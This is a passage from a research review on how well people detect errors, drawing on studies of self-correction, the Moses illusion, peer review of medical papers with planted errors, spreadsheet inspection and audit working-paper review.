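Alexander describes two experiments that measured how often people find their own errors. In each, 16 people thought aloud while they worked. Participants in Allwood (1984) solved statistical problems, and those in Rizzo and colleagues (1987) looked up and combined items in a computer database. In Rizzo's first condition the tasks varied in complexity, and in the second people looked for a different item each time within the same record. The table gives the share of errors that people did not find themselves.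 Allwood's categories differ from Rizzo's, but Alexander treats them as equivalent.

| Experiment | Slips | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood, statistical problems | 13% | 48% | No comparable figure |
| Rizzo, first condition | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Rizzo, second condition | 5% | 6% | 32% |

These results only partly support the account. Allwood's participants missed their method errors at nearly four times the rate they missed their slips. In Rizzo's first condition, however, the three types of error were almost equally easy to find. In the second, knowledge-based mistakes were much harder to find, but rule-based mistakes were about as easy as slips. The studies had few participants and very different tasks, so it is hard to know how large the difference would be elsewhere.

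People usually noticed slips suddenly, often just after making them, but they found most knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked odd. So a mistake can give a signal, but whether a wrong method produces a suspicious answer depends on the work. A database search that returns nothing looks suspicious, but a saving of £2.1 million from closing a depot looks plausible whether or not the calculation includes the rent.

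Checks that people made routinely, without suspecting a mistake, found few errors. They accounted for 2% of execution errors and 5% of method errors in Allwood's experiment, and for between 2% and 10% of each type in Rizzo's. This may be partly because people had already found the easier errors in other ways, or because they rarely made such checks.

People find far fewer of their own errors when the work gives them no feedback. Alexander also describes a hospital study by Barker (1962), in which an observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses giving medication, more than a third of which were missed doses. The nurses noticed none of the 93 errors. People appeared to do better in a diary study by Sellen (1990), where only about 16% of errors needed another person to point them out, but the participants could only record errors that they or somebody else had found.

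Alexander's own study used incident reports that pilots had sent to the American Aviation Safety Reporting System. Few of the reported errors were slips, probably because pilots correct most slips before they become dangerous. Most were mistakes or forgotten actions, and in most of these cases an air traffic controller had to step in.

All these figures are about people's own errors, so they cannot be used as detection rates for reviewers. A reviewer does not share the author's intention and may notice a wrong method because they would have done the work differently. But a reviewer trained in the same method who would have made the same mistake has no more reason than the author to find it odd.

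### What reduces the misses?

Kamas and colleagues tried several ways to help students catch false questions. In all but one experiment, the students had to answer the normal questions and say "can't say" to the false ones. In the other, they only had to press a button to indicate whether a question was distorted. The table compares each method with a control group or condition.

| Change | False questions caught | Correct questions wrongly rejected |
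|---|---|---|
| Students first studied the fact with the key word in capitals ("NOAH took two animals…") | 70% → 75% | 3% → 4% |
| Students only had to spot errors, not answer the questions | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% |
| The question had the key word in capitals ("MOSES") | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% |
| The same, in a second experiment | 53% → 66% | 4% → 6% |
| A preceding question brought out a difference ("What sea did Moses part?") | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% |

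Students often became more suspicious of every question, as the third column shows, so the second column alone makes the changes look more useful than they were. On a measure of sensitivity that, like d′, takes false alarms into account, the first two changes did not make students significantly better at telling false questions from correct ones. Capitals did, but they also made students more likely to reject correct questions. Even with the false word in capitals, students answered about a quarter of the false questions as if nothing was wrong.

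Only the last change made students better at finding errors without making them more suspicious in general. A question about the Red Sea reminded them of something true of Moses but not of Noah, which made the difference easier to notice. This helps less in practice than in the experiment, because the researchers had to know which word was wrong before they could write the question. But it suggests that thinking about the details of a claim is more useful than looking harder at its words.

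Other experiments seem to show larger improvements. In a Dutch experiment listed by Büttner, people told to concentrate on accuracy missed 18% of errors, compared with 33% for people told to balance accuracy and speed. In a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo, people missed 9% of errors when the sentence put the false word in focus ("It was Moses who…") and 34% when it put another word in focus. But Kamas and colleagues point out that the French experiment lacked the correct sentences needed for comparison, so people may only have become more willing to reject whatever was in focus. Büttner's table doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the Dutch experiment either.

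Paying students for correct answers did little to help them catch false questions. In two of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, with 613 students in total, some students won or lost 30 cents for each answer and could earn up to €12. They answered 39% of the false questions as if they were normal, compared with 45% for students who were not paid by results. Most of the difference came from paid students choosing "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing, and they did not give significantly more correct answers. So laziness is not the main reason people miss these errors, and a reviewer with a lot at stake may not be much better at catching them.

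The effect of warnings is harder to judge, because nearly all participants in these experiments knew that some questions would be false, so their error rates are those of readers who were already alert. The Baker and Anderson experiment described earlier did compare people with and without a warning, and the warning made no difference.

How common errors are seems to matter more. *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people were better at catching false questions when these were more common. In most Moses experiments, half of the questions are false, a far higher share than a reviewer is likely to see in any report. Nakata writes in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking* that because most items on a safety checklist are fine, people get used to answering "yes" and may do so even when something is wrong. He gives no measurements, but his explanation fits the results on false questions.

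Missing a false statement can also make people believe it. Kamas and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered questions about facts such as who took the animals on the Ark. People who had earlier seen the false version of a question answered with the false name or word 14% of the time, compared with about 3% for people who had seen the correct version or one that left the name out. So reading a false statement in a draft may make a reviewer slightly worse at judging that fact.

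Finally, surface errors can draw attention away from false statements. Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested the effect of a typo or a missing word in three studies. The surface error seemed to distract people from the false word, and the researchers found no clear evidence that noticing this error made them read more deeply. A reviewer who corrects typos while reading for content may therefore miss more of the false statements. However, Speckmann and Unkelbach cite research in which text that was harder to process reduced the illusion, which would be a reason to worry about the polished prose of AI systems.

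## How many errors do peer reviewers find?

Scientific journals choose peer reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, so reviewers ought to be better at finding conceptual errors than the students who took part in most of the experiments so far. Since the 1990s, medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with planted errors. In three large experiments, reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors on average.

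### Planted errors in medical papers

The British Medical Journal (BMJ) ran one of the first of these experiments. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. The experiment mainly tested whether people review better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their review, and neither made a significant difference.

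Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious paper about a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, which contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent it to all its reviewers, and 203 returned a review. All but four of them recommended what the journal should do with the paper.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
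| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

On average across the three groups, reviewers found about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. 68% of reviewers did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Journals depend on reviewers to catch this kind of error, which the Leeds consultant also made in claiming that the new delivery hours drove customers away.

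The largest of the three experiments also took place at the BMJ. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recruited 609 reviewers, about half of those they considered. They disguised three published reports of randomised trials (experiments that assign people to treatments by chance) and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. The trials dealt with subjects relevant to every branch of medicine, such as medical records, so that few reviewers would be outside their field. Reviewers received the papers one at a time, several months apart, and some had training after the first.

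Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, later looked at which errors the reviewers had found. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. In all three, they were most likely to report biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance influenced who got which treatment. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

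The researchers warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors that concern a study's context, presumably including a weak reason for doing it. That fits the scale of errors fairly well. A reviewer can judge the randomisation from a few sentences in the methods section, and courses on appraising trials teach people to check it. But a reviewer has to know what other people have already found to judge whether a study was worth doing.

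The averages for the second and third papers are probably a little too high, because weaker reviewers dropped out. Reviewers who stopped after the first paper found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, while those who went on to review others found 2.67. Each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing.

The reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study, and Schroter and colleagues could not tell whether this made the reviewers more or less careful. Some reviewers searched for the papers and found that they came from published articles. Some of them then assumed that the research must be good, while others guessed that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder.

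### Errors that were visible on the page

Most of the major errors in these experiments were faults of method, which can take much thought to find. That difficulty may not fully explain the low rates, because readers can also miss errors that require only simple arithmetic. The readers recruited by Cole and colleagues found only 4.7% of the discrepancies in the heart failure report.

Many of these errors were easy to check. One table gave the control group's oxygen consumption as 1,546 ml per minute at the start and 1,539 at the end, a change of −7, but listed the change as −29.3. The report also recorded check-ups for patients who, according to another part of it, had already died or dropped out.

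The readers were people the researchers approached at conferences and workplaces in seven countries, not journal reviewers. Half were medical students, but the median number of discrepancies found was zero among the other readers too. Readers who reported their time typically spent about 20 minutes. Even those who had published research and spent at least that long found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. The best reader found 26 of the 39.

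The report had also been through much more checking than most papers. After peer review and publication, critics complained about it, the journal's editors re-evaluated it, and a statistician reviewed it again before the journal cleared it. Perhaps these people saw many of the discrepancies and thought them unimportant, but readers who saw the full list mostly disagreed. Of those who gave an opinion on what should happen next, only 6.5% wanted the report left as it was, and 33% wanted it retracted.

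The table puts the four studies side by side.

| Study | Readers | Errors in the text | Average number found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 BMJ reviewers | 8 planted weaknesses | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal | 10 planted major errors | 3.4 | 34% |
| Baxt and colleagues | The same reviewers | 13 planted minor errors | 3.0 | 23% |
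| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 BMJ reviewers per paper | 9 planted major errors in each of three papers | 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 | 29%, 30% and 33% |
| Cole and colleagues | 260 students, doctors and scientists | 39 natural discrepancies | 1.8 | 4.7% |

Readers caught the discrepancies at by far the lowest rate, although discrepancies should be easier to find than faults of method if only depth mattered. The comparison is unfair, since these readers were less experienced and worked faster. The number of errors in a text also matters. The average reader found about two discrepancies, and the average BMJ reviewer found two or three major errors. If people tend to report two or three problems no matter how many there are, the detection rate will be lower in texts with more errors. The reviewers in the Baxt study don't quite fit this pattern, since they each reported about six major and minor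 errors combined.

Still, the results for discrepancies suggest that careful readers miss some errors that are plainly on the page. People who read a paper for its argument seem to accept most of its numbers without checking them.

All these rates are for individual reviewers, whereas journals usually use at least two. If two reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, they would find 51% between them. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors, such as biased randomisation, and overlook the same ones.

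### Why did reviewers report more major errors than minor ones?

In the proofreading experiments, readers were best at finding misspellings, which usually matter least. The reviewers in the Baxt study reported a larger share of the major errors than of the minor ones, whether they recommended acceptance, revision or rejection. "Major" and "minor" describe how much an error matters, so this doesn't mean that the reviewers found conceptual errors easier to see than surface errors. The minor errors may have been harder to spot, but there are at least three other possible explanations for the difference.

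One explanation is that reviewers look mainly for problems that would decide whether the journal should publish the paper. Biased randomisation, the error BMJ reviewers reported most, is such a problem. Many readers in the discrepancy study also concentrated on the conclusions, despite their instructions. This focus probably explains part of the difference, but reviewers still miss important errors. Two thirds of Baxt's reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, which is among the most important problems for a decision about publication.

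Reviewers very likely also notice small faults and leave them out. A review is meant to advise an editor, and a long list of trivial corrections can bury the important points. Many reviewers presumably expect the authors or a copy-editor to deal with the rest. To measure how often this happens, somebody would have to ask reviewers afterwards or pay them to report everything. Without that evidence, the 23% for minor errors is a poor guide to how many such errors reviewers notice.

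The third explanation is that reviewers stop once they have found enough to reject the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, describes doing this in a letter to Times Higher Education. The BMJ had sent her a paper with eight planted errors, apparently the one that Godlee and colleagues used, without telling her it was part of an experiment. She told the editors that it had several fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if they wanted more comments for the authors, but they never asked. She suspects that many other reviewers also wrote a quick paragraph to "hole the paper below the waterline" and went back to their jobs. She argues that review is a matter of interpretation and judgement, and that the BMJ was treating it as a technical task of spotting errors.

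Schroter and colleagues also accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped early. Experiments of this kind are especially prone to this, because a paper with nine major errors is much worse than anything the BMJ would normally send out for review.

But stopping early after finding a fatal flaw can only explain errors missed by reviewers who recommended rejection, and these reviewers found the most errors. The 15 people who recommended accepting Baxt's paper had evidently not found a fatal flaw, and they reported 17% of the major errors. The 67 who recommended revision had good reason to list everything that needed fixing, and they reported 30%. At the BMJ, too, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. In that study, 42% of the reviewers who later dropped out and 30% of those who continued did not recommend rejecting the first paper.

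So the experiments underestimate what reviewers like Greenhalgh could find, perhaps by a lot, but reviewers did miss many of the errors. How much the difference matters depends on the purpose of the review. A journal deciding only whether to reject a paper loses little if the reviewer stops at the third fatal flaw. A consultancy correcting a report for a client needs a list of all the serious errors, which a reviewer with the habits of a journal referee may not provide.

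Reviewers' opinion of a paper's result may also affect how many errors they report. Emerson and colleagues (2010) gave reviewers one of two versions of an invented paper, one reporting that a treatment worked and the other reporting no difference. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers of the no-difference version found more errors, and reviewers of the positive version rated the methods higher. Presumably, at least some reviewers of the positive version could have found more errors. A manager who likes a report's recommendation may also find fewer of the report's errors.

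### What review leaves out of published trials

Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, studied how review changed ordinary papers rather than ones with planted errors. They compared the first and last versions of 93 reports of randomised trials from 2012, using a group of medical journals that publish every version of a manuscript along with the reviewers' comments.

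To find omissions, they checked each version against CONSORT, a standard list of what a randomised trial report should contain. For example, the report should describe how the researchers generated the random sequence and how they concealed it so that nobody could steer a patient into a particular group. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether the randomisation was biased.

Many of the published reports still lacked such information. The table shows how often an item was missing from both versions and how often the authors added it during review. The last column divides the second figure by the sum of the two, which gives a rough estimate of the share of gaps filled during review.

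| Item | Missing before and after review | Added during review | Share of gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the researchers generated the random sequence | 35 | 11 | 24% |
| How they concealed it | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| Whether the trial was blinded | 46 | 11 | 19% |
| How they calculated the number of patients needed | 32 | 9 | 22% |

These shares only approximate detection rates. Authors sometimes ignored a request or answered it without changing the paper, and academic editors, whose comments the journals did not usually publish, may have asked for some of the additions. The sample also excludes any rejected manuscripts. But the shares are close to a result in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019), which compared ordinary peer review with a checklist tool. Ordinary review caught 19% of the inadequately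 reported items and also queried about 20% of the adequate ones.

Omissions are usually hard to detect, but these reviewers could consult CONSORT, a public list of exactly what a report should include, which the journals endorsed. Checking a report against the main items took the researchers 15 to 20 minutes. Yet reviewers mentioned CONSORT for only 22% of the manuscripts. Most probably read the paper from beginning to end and responded to what it contained.

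The authors did rewrite their papers during review, typically deleting 11% of the original words and adding 20%. Reviewers also did well at the conceptual task of noticing when authors claimed too much. In 27 cases, authors toned down a conclusion at a reviewer's request to match the results better. That is more encouraging than Baxt's result, although nobody counted how many other conclusions needed toning down.

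Some reviewers' requests made the papers worse. In 15 cases, reviewers asked for analyses that were not in the original plan, for example of a particular subgroup of patients, and the published paper did not say that the authors had added them later. If researchers divide patients into enough subgroups, a treatment will appear to work in one of them by chance, so readers need to know which analyses were planned in advance. In three other cases, the changes made the conclusion stronger than the results supported. A mistaken request from a reviewer can do more harm than a false alarm in proofreading, which wastes only a minute, because the request can introduce a new conceptual error and authors who want to be published have a strong incentive to comply.

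### Do training and experience help?

Training should help if reviewers miss errors because they don't know what to look for, and the second BMJ experiment was mainly designed to test this. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received similar material to study at home, and a third had no training. The table shows the average number of major errors, out of nine, that reviewers in each group reported.

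| Group | Second paper, two to three months after training | Third paper, about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-study | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find nearly one more error in the second paper. By the third paper, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for reviewers' earlier scores and the number of comparisons. They conclude that the benefit was no longer apparent. It may have shrunk rather than disappeared, since the trained groups still scored higher and the gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved. Those reviewers may have improved through practice or because the third paper was easier.

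Training also made reviewers more willing to reject the papers. For the second paper, 92% of the self-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. The difference between the self-study and untrained groups was just as large for the third paper. If the aim is to keep bad papers out, the additional rejections may matter more than the extra error caught. But even the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors. About four in five of those asked had expected the training to improve their reviews, but editors who scored the reviews found only a slight improvement in the self-study group, smaller than the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

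Other research on training gives similar results. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on review quality, although results varied a lot between trials. The trials tested courses, feedback from editors and mentoring by senior reviewers. A more recent review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, found that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

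Short courses may be too short to help, in which case people with years of training should review better. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, tested this at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the journal that had sent out Baxt's invented paper. They asked 306 reviewers about their background and compared the answers with the marks out of five that editors had given the reviewers' 2,856 reviews.

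Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and experience of leading a funded research project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers from university hospitals did somewhat better than others. Reviewers who had assessed grant applications or sat on an editorial board also did somewhat better, but each kind of experience predicted a higher score on only one of the two measures of quality. Members of research ethics committees did worse, for no obvious reason. All the characteristics together were almost useless for prediction. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a model using them would pick the acceptable one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

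This does not rule out that expertise affects how many errors people find. The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did badly, and editors rated fewer than 7% of the reviews unsatisfactory, so there was little variation for expertise to explain. The marks also reflect the editors' opinions, and an editor who missed an error could easily give full marks to a review that missed it too.

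Callaham and Tercier found four earlier studies of the same question, which offer a little more support for statistical training. In a study of 420 manuscripts at the BMJ, reviewers who were under 40 or had trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these factors explained only 2% of the variation in quality. The time reviewers reported spending on a review did not predict its quality. In a 1983 study at another journal, the most eminent reviewers wrote the smallest share of good reviews and refused the most requests to review.

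One of the four studies found a much larger effect. Reviewers had an 87% chance of producing a good review if they were under 40, came from a leading university, were known to the editor and did not know who had written the paper. Reviewers with none of these characteristics had a 7% chance. But only 4% of reviewers had all four, and only three editors rated the reviews, and those editors may have favoured reviewers they knew.

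Nearly all the studies of experience used editors' ratings, but Cole and colleagues counted errors directly. Readers with more publications found more discrepancies, though the correlation was only 0.13. An organisation therefore can't learn much from its senior people's CVs about which of them are good at finding errors. Callaham and Tercier recommend that journals rate every review, which would at least identify people who regularly write poor ones. To find out who misses errors that the editor also missed, someone would have to give reviewers a text with known errors.

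## Which errors are caught in spreadsheets, audit files, medical reports and proofs?

The experiments at medical journals mostly compared major errors with minor ones, so they can't settle whether detection falls as errors become more conceptual. Research on spreadsheets and audits addresses that question more directly. The steepest fall in detection is in Panko's 2008 table, mentioned earlier, which gives three rates.

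| Type of error | Examples | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | Typing the wrong number, pointing to the wrong cell | 85–99% |
| Formula error | Using the wrong formula, or writing the right one incorrectly | 40–60% |
| Modelling error | Misunderstanding the requirements, leaving something out | About 0% |

If these figures are right, a reviewer will find nearly all the typing errors in a spreadsheet and none of the errors in its overall design. Panko says these rough numbers come from various studies of how people develop and test spreadsheets, but he doesn't say which study supports which row. The only experiment he names is his own from 1999, which he describes as a limited test of an earlier set of categories (mechanical errors, logic errors and omissions).

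### The experiment behind the table

Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, describes an experiment in which 60 undergraduates inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Panko tried to keep them from rushing. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and the groups found 83%. The groups only pooled the errors their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone.

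The group result indicates how much the errors differed in difficulty. If all the errors had been equally hard to find and the students had found them independently, three students would have found 95% between them. The actual figure was lower, probably because students tended to miss the same errors. For example, if each student had a 90% chance of finding each of four errors and a 36% chance of finding each of the other four, individuals would still average 63%, but three students together would find only 87%. Panko also reports that some types of error were especially hard to find and that pooling helped most with those.

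If all 20 groups had missed the same two of the eight errors, they could have averaged at most 75%. They averaged more than that, so there was at most one error that no group found. This experiment therefore can't show that reviewers find almost no modelling errors in general.

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, gives some other support for the low figure. He writes that people rarely detect omissions, especially when the author has misunderstood the situation, but he cites two older works on human error, one by Reason and one by Woods, rather than a spreadsheet experiment. An inspector who knows what the client asked for should do better, and Panko recommends that the author explain the requirements before an inspection so that inspectors can find omissions. Reviewers of trial reports had a public checklist, and about a fifth of the gaps in those reports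 were filled during review. "About 0%" is a reasonable warning to anyone who reviews a document without knowing its purpose, but it is not a measured rate.

### The other two rows

The 85–99% detection rate for slips looks too high for reviewers. Panko's later figure for simple spelling errors is 81%, and he describes an experiment by Anderson (2004) in which fewer than 60% of experienced spreadsheet developers caught even the simplest errors. But in experiments by Allwood and Rizzo, people found 84–95% of their own slips, which is close to the 85–99% range. Since Panko drew on studies of development as well as testing, the top row may partly describe people who noticed their own typing errors as they made them, which is probably easier than finding someone else's errors afterwards.

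The 40–60% detection rate for formula errors is hard to distinguish from the average for errors of all types. In the same article, Panko says that individual inspectors find 40–60% of all errors in software and 50–60% of planted errors in spreadsheets. By 2016 he had lowered the software figure to 20–40%, so detection rates in the two fields may be less alike than he first thought.

The categories also overlap. In one experiment, participants built a spreadsheet for a project in which crews of two would take three eight-hour days to put up a wall. Many left out the number of workers, days or hours. Panko counts these errors as omissions, but adds that researchers on human error would call them lapses, because the participants had too many numbers to remember. In his 2008 table, the same forgotten number could have a detection rate of 99% if classified by its cause, as a lapse, or zero if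 classified by its effect on the spreadsheet, as an omission.

The overall catch rate depends heavily on the share of errors that are omissions. The table below shows the types of error people made in two of Panko's experiments. The last column shows how many a reviewer would catch if the rates in the 2008 table were right: 92% for mechanical errors, 50% for logic errors and zero for omissions.

| Experiment | Mechanical | Logic | Omission | A reviewer would catch |
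|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panko and Halverson (2001) | 23% | 45% | 31% | 44% |
| Panko and Sprague (1998), the wall project | 3% | 44% | 53% | 25% |

Both results are well below the rate of about 60% in experiments with planted errors. To average 63% at the same rates, a spreadsheet would need to contain about three slips for every seven formula errors, and no modelling errors. So either the table understates how often reviewers catch modelling errors, or researchers plant few of them. The second would not be surprising, since it's easier to change a formula than to invent a plausible spreadsheet that answers the wrong question.

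### Other spreadsheet experiments

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) reports that participants found 63% of the planted errors in eight laboratory experiments with 982 people. Two years later, Panko gave an average of 60% for nine experiments with more than 1,000 people. These are presumably mostly the same experiments, so the second average does little to confirm the first. Panko also says that studies of error detection often used the same spreadsheet and method, so the average may depend heavily on how hard the errors in that spreadsheet were to find.

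Anderson's experiment better shows how detection varies between errors, because the same people looked for all of them. The spreadsheet contained 14 errors, some more complex than others. Detection rates were below 10% for three errors, below 40% for half, and at most 60% for the simplest, so the average can't have been higher than about 44%. No participant found every error. Anderson's participants were experienced developers, yet they did worse than Panko's undergraduates, probably because the errors were harder.

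In his 1999 experiment, Panko found that inspectors caught fewer errors in longer formulas, but an error in a long formula is not necessarily conceptual. A misplaced bracket may be hard to find there even though spotting it takes no knowledge of the business. A short formula may also contain a conceptual error, such as applying the wrong tax rule. Panko warns against inspecting only the long formulas, because a spreadsheet usually has many more short ones, which probably contain most of its errors.

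Experience with spreadsheets seems to help inspectors less than one would expect. Panko describes a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people with more spreadsheet experience finished an inspection sooner but found no more errors. In other experiments with the same task, the results were also about the same no matter who inspected.

Nearly all these experiments used planted errors, but Aurigemma and Panko used natural ones that people had made while building a simple spreadsheet model. Human inspectors did about as well as in earlier research, which suggests that planted errors are not much easier to find than natural ones. Two widely used programs that search spreadsheets for warning signs did very badly with every type of error.

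A detection rate of 60% leaves many errors in a large spreadsheet. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. At that rate, a spreadsheet with 100 such cells would have about four errors. If a reviewer finds each one with a probability of 60%, the chance that none remains is only about 21%. At the 83% detection rate that Panko's groups achieved, the chance would be about half. Consistent with these estimates, specialists, mostly from commercial auditing firms, found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were already using, after spending several days on each.

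### Mechanical and conceptual errors in audit files

Auditors record each test they do on a company's accounts, and what they concluded from it, in working papers. Staff auditors, the most junior rank, do most of the routine tests. A senior auditor or a manager then reviews the working papers in detail, and any later reviews are usually more general (Ballou, 1996, *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review*). Because every file is reviewed this way, researchers can test reviewers on a task they do at work.

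Auditing researchers divide errors into mechanical and conceptual ones. In *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) define mechanical errors as wrong calculations or numbers copied incorrectly from elsewhere in the file. They define conceptual errors as cases where the auditor misapplied a procedure or misinterpreted its result, and so failed to do further work that the result required. In the Leeds paragraph, the 30% drop would be a mechanical error and the treatment of head-office rent a conceptual one. Not all mechanical errors are surface errors, since a reviewer may have to compare several pages to find one.

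Carrasco (2016) makes the distinction clearer in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development* by listing the errors she planted in a file on a company's investments.

| Error in the file | Carrasco's category |
|---|---|
| No reference to where the auditor had checked the sale prices | Mechanical |
| No signature from the person who prepared a working paper | Mechanical |
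| A correction for interest that left out the interest on one investment | Mechanical |
| A correction with the debit and credit reversed | Mechanical |
| Investments other than the permitted types of shares and bonds | Mechanical |
| A bond in the wrong accounting category | Conceptual |
| A short-term company loan in the wrong accounting category | Conceptual |
| A signature for checking current values, although the auditor had checked only the purchase price | Conceptual |

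Her 67 participants were master's students in accounting, with an average of about seven weeks of audit experience. They found one of the eight errors on average. Her figures work out at about 10% of the mechanical errors and 17% of the conceptual ones, the reverse of the order expected from the scale of errors. The scoring was generous, because any comment that asked for more work, discussion or advice about the point counted as a detection.

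With only five errors of one type and three of the other, one unusually easy or hard error could have produced this difference. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that beginners will catch mechanical errors. Noticing a missing signature takes little knowledge of investments, but a new auditor may not know that it should be there. In one group, Carrasco's averages for mechanical and conceptual errors add up to 1.64 per student, but she gives the total as 1.57.

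Before the test, half of the students had prepared a similar audit file and the other half had reviewed one. Some students in each half also had a person in the room who played an audit manager but would not be checking their work. Students who had prepared a file and had the "manager" in the room found 23% of the mechanical errors, compared with 5–8% in the other three groups. All four groups found between 14% and 23% of the conceptual errors, with no significant differences. Practice and a sense of being watched may have made the students more careful with details without improving their judgement, but the group with both had only 14 members.

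### Rank and knowledge of the industry

Professional auditors do better than these students, but still miss many errors. Gold and colleagues write that reviewers in experiments rarely find more than 50% of the errors, even in highly simplified files. The detection rate depends on the type of error and the reviewer.

Ramsay (1994) found that audit managers were better than seniors, the rank below, at finding conceptual errors, while seniors were better at finding mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one level down, with seniors more accurate at identifying conceptual errors and staff auditors more accurate at identifying mechanical ones.

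These experiments compare managers with juniors on each type of error. They show that expertise changes the size of the gap between detection rates for conceptual and mechanical errors, which a single rate for "auditors" hides. They don't show that managers find more conceptual errors than mechanical ones, or that juniors do the opposite, since both ranks could find conceptual errors harder to catch.

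Harding and Trotman attribute the pattern to reviewers looking more for conceptual errors as they rise in rank. A manager who could easily check an addition may not do so. This fits the eye-tracking experiments on proofreading, in which people read differently depending on the errors they were looking for. Memory may also play a part. Ballou describes a study by Moeckel (1990) in which experienced auditors misremembered evidence in ways that matched what they already knew, which could lead a reviewer to overlook a slightly wrong figure. Less experienced auditors more often failed to connect separate pieces of evidence, and so could miss a contradiction between two documents.

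Auditors of different ranks miss different errors, so they catch more when their reviews are combined. Harding and Trotman combined the results of people who had reviewed the file separately, and found that a staff auditor and a senior together caught more errors than two seniors or two staff auditors. Bamber and Ramsay (1997) tested 35 managers and 39 seniors in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, and also found that the two ranks combined did better than either alone. However, telling each rank to look for only one type of error made reviewers less accurate.

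Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, tested auditors inside and outside the industry they specialised in. Inside it, managers found more conceptual errors and seniors found more mechanical ones. Outside it, the auditors were not effective at finding errors, and combining the two ranks no longer had the same benefit. Gold and colleagues cite a 75% detection rate from this experiment for specialists looking for errors common in their own industry, the highest they mention for any group of auditors.

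Owhoso and colleagues also compared auditors who worked in teams with auditors who worked alone and had their results combined afterward. In their own industry, the teams found fewer mechanical errors than the combined individuals but about as many conceptual ones. Outside it, they found fewer of both. As with the meetings in Panko's experiment, working together added nothing to what the members could find separately. One possible reason is that each auditor assumed the other had checked the arithmetic.

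In an experiment by Asare and McDaniel that Ballou describes, reviewers who knew the reputation of the person who had prepared the file found more wrong conclusions in a complex task, but not in simpler ones. Reviewers presumably use a preparer's reputation to decide where to look harder, although they could also trust a good colleague too much.

General experience made little difference to how well peer reviewers or Galletta's inspectors performed, but knowledge of the particular subject helped the auditors a lot. For the Leeds report, a manager who has closed several depots would probably be a better reviewer than a more senior consultant who has only worked with banks.

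### Reviewers are too confident

Reviewers could compensate for some of these weaknesses if they knew which errors they were likely to miss. In *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005) tested how well auditors' confidence in their judgements matched their accuracy. A well-calibrated reviewer who is 80% sure of each of 100 judgements will get about 80 of them right. The auditors were overconfident, and the researchers found no difference between staff and seniors or between mechanical and conceptual errors.

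The seniors were therefore better at finding conceptual errors but no better at judging their own limits. Reviewers also showed no sign of being less certain than usual about the type of error they were worse at finding, so a partner can't rely on asking a senior which parts of a file still need checking. Panko's students were also overconfident when they inspected the spreadsheet alone. Aurigemma and Panko cite several earlier studies, including one by Howe and Simkin, which found that spreadsheet developers overestimate both how accurately they build models and how well they find errors.

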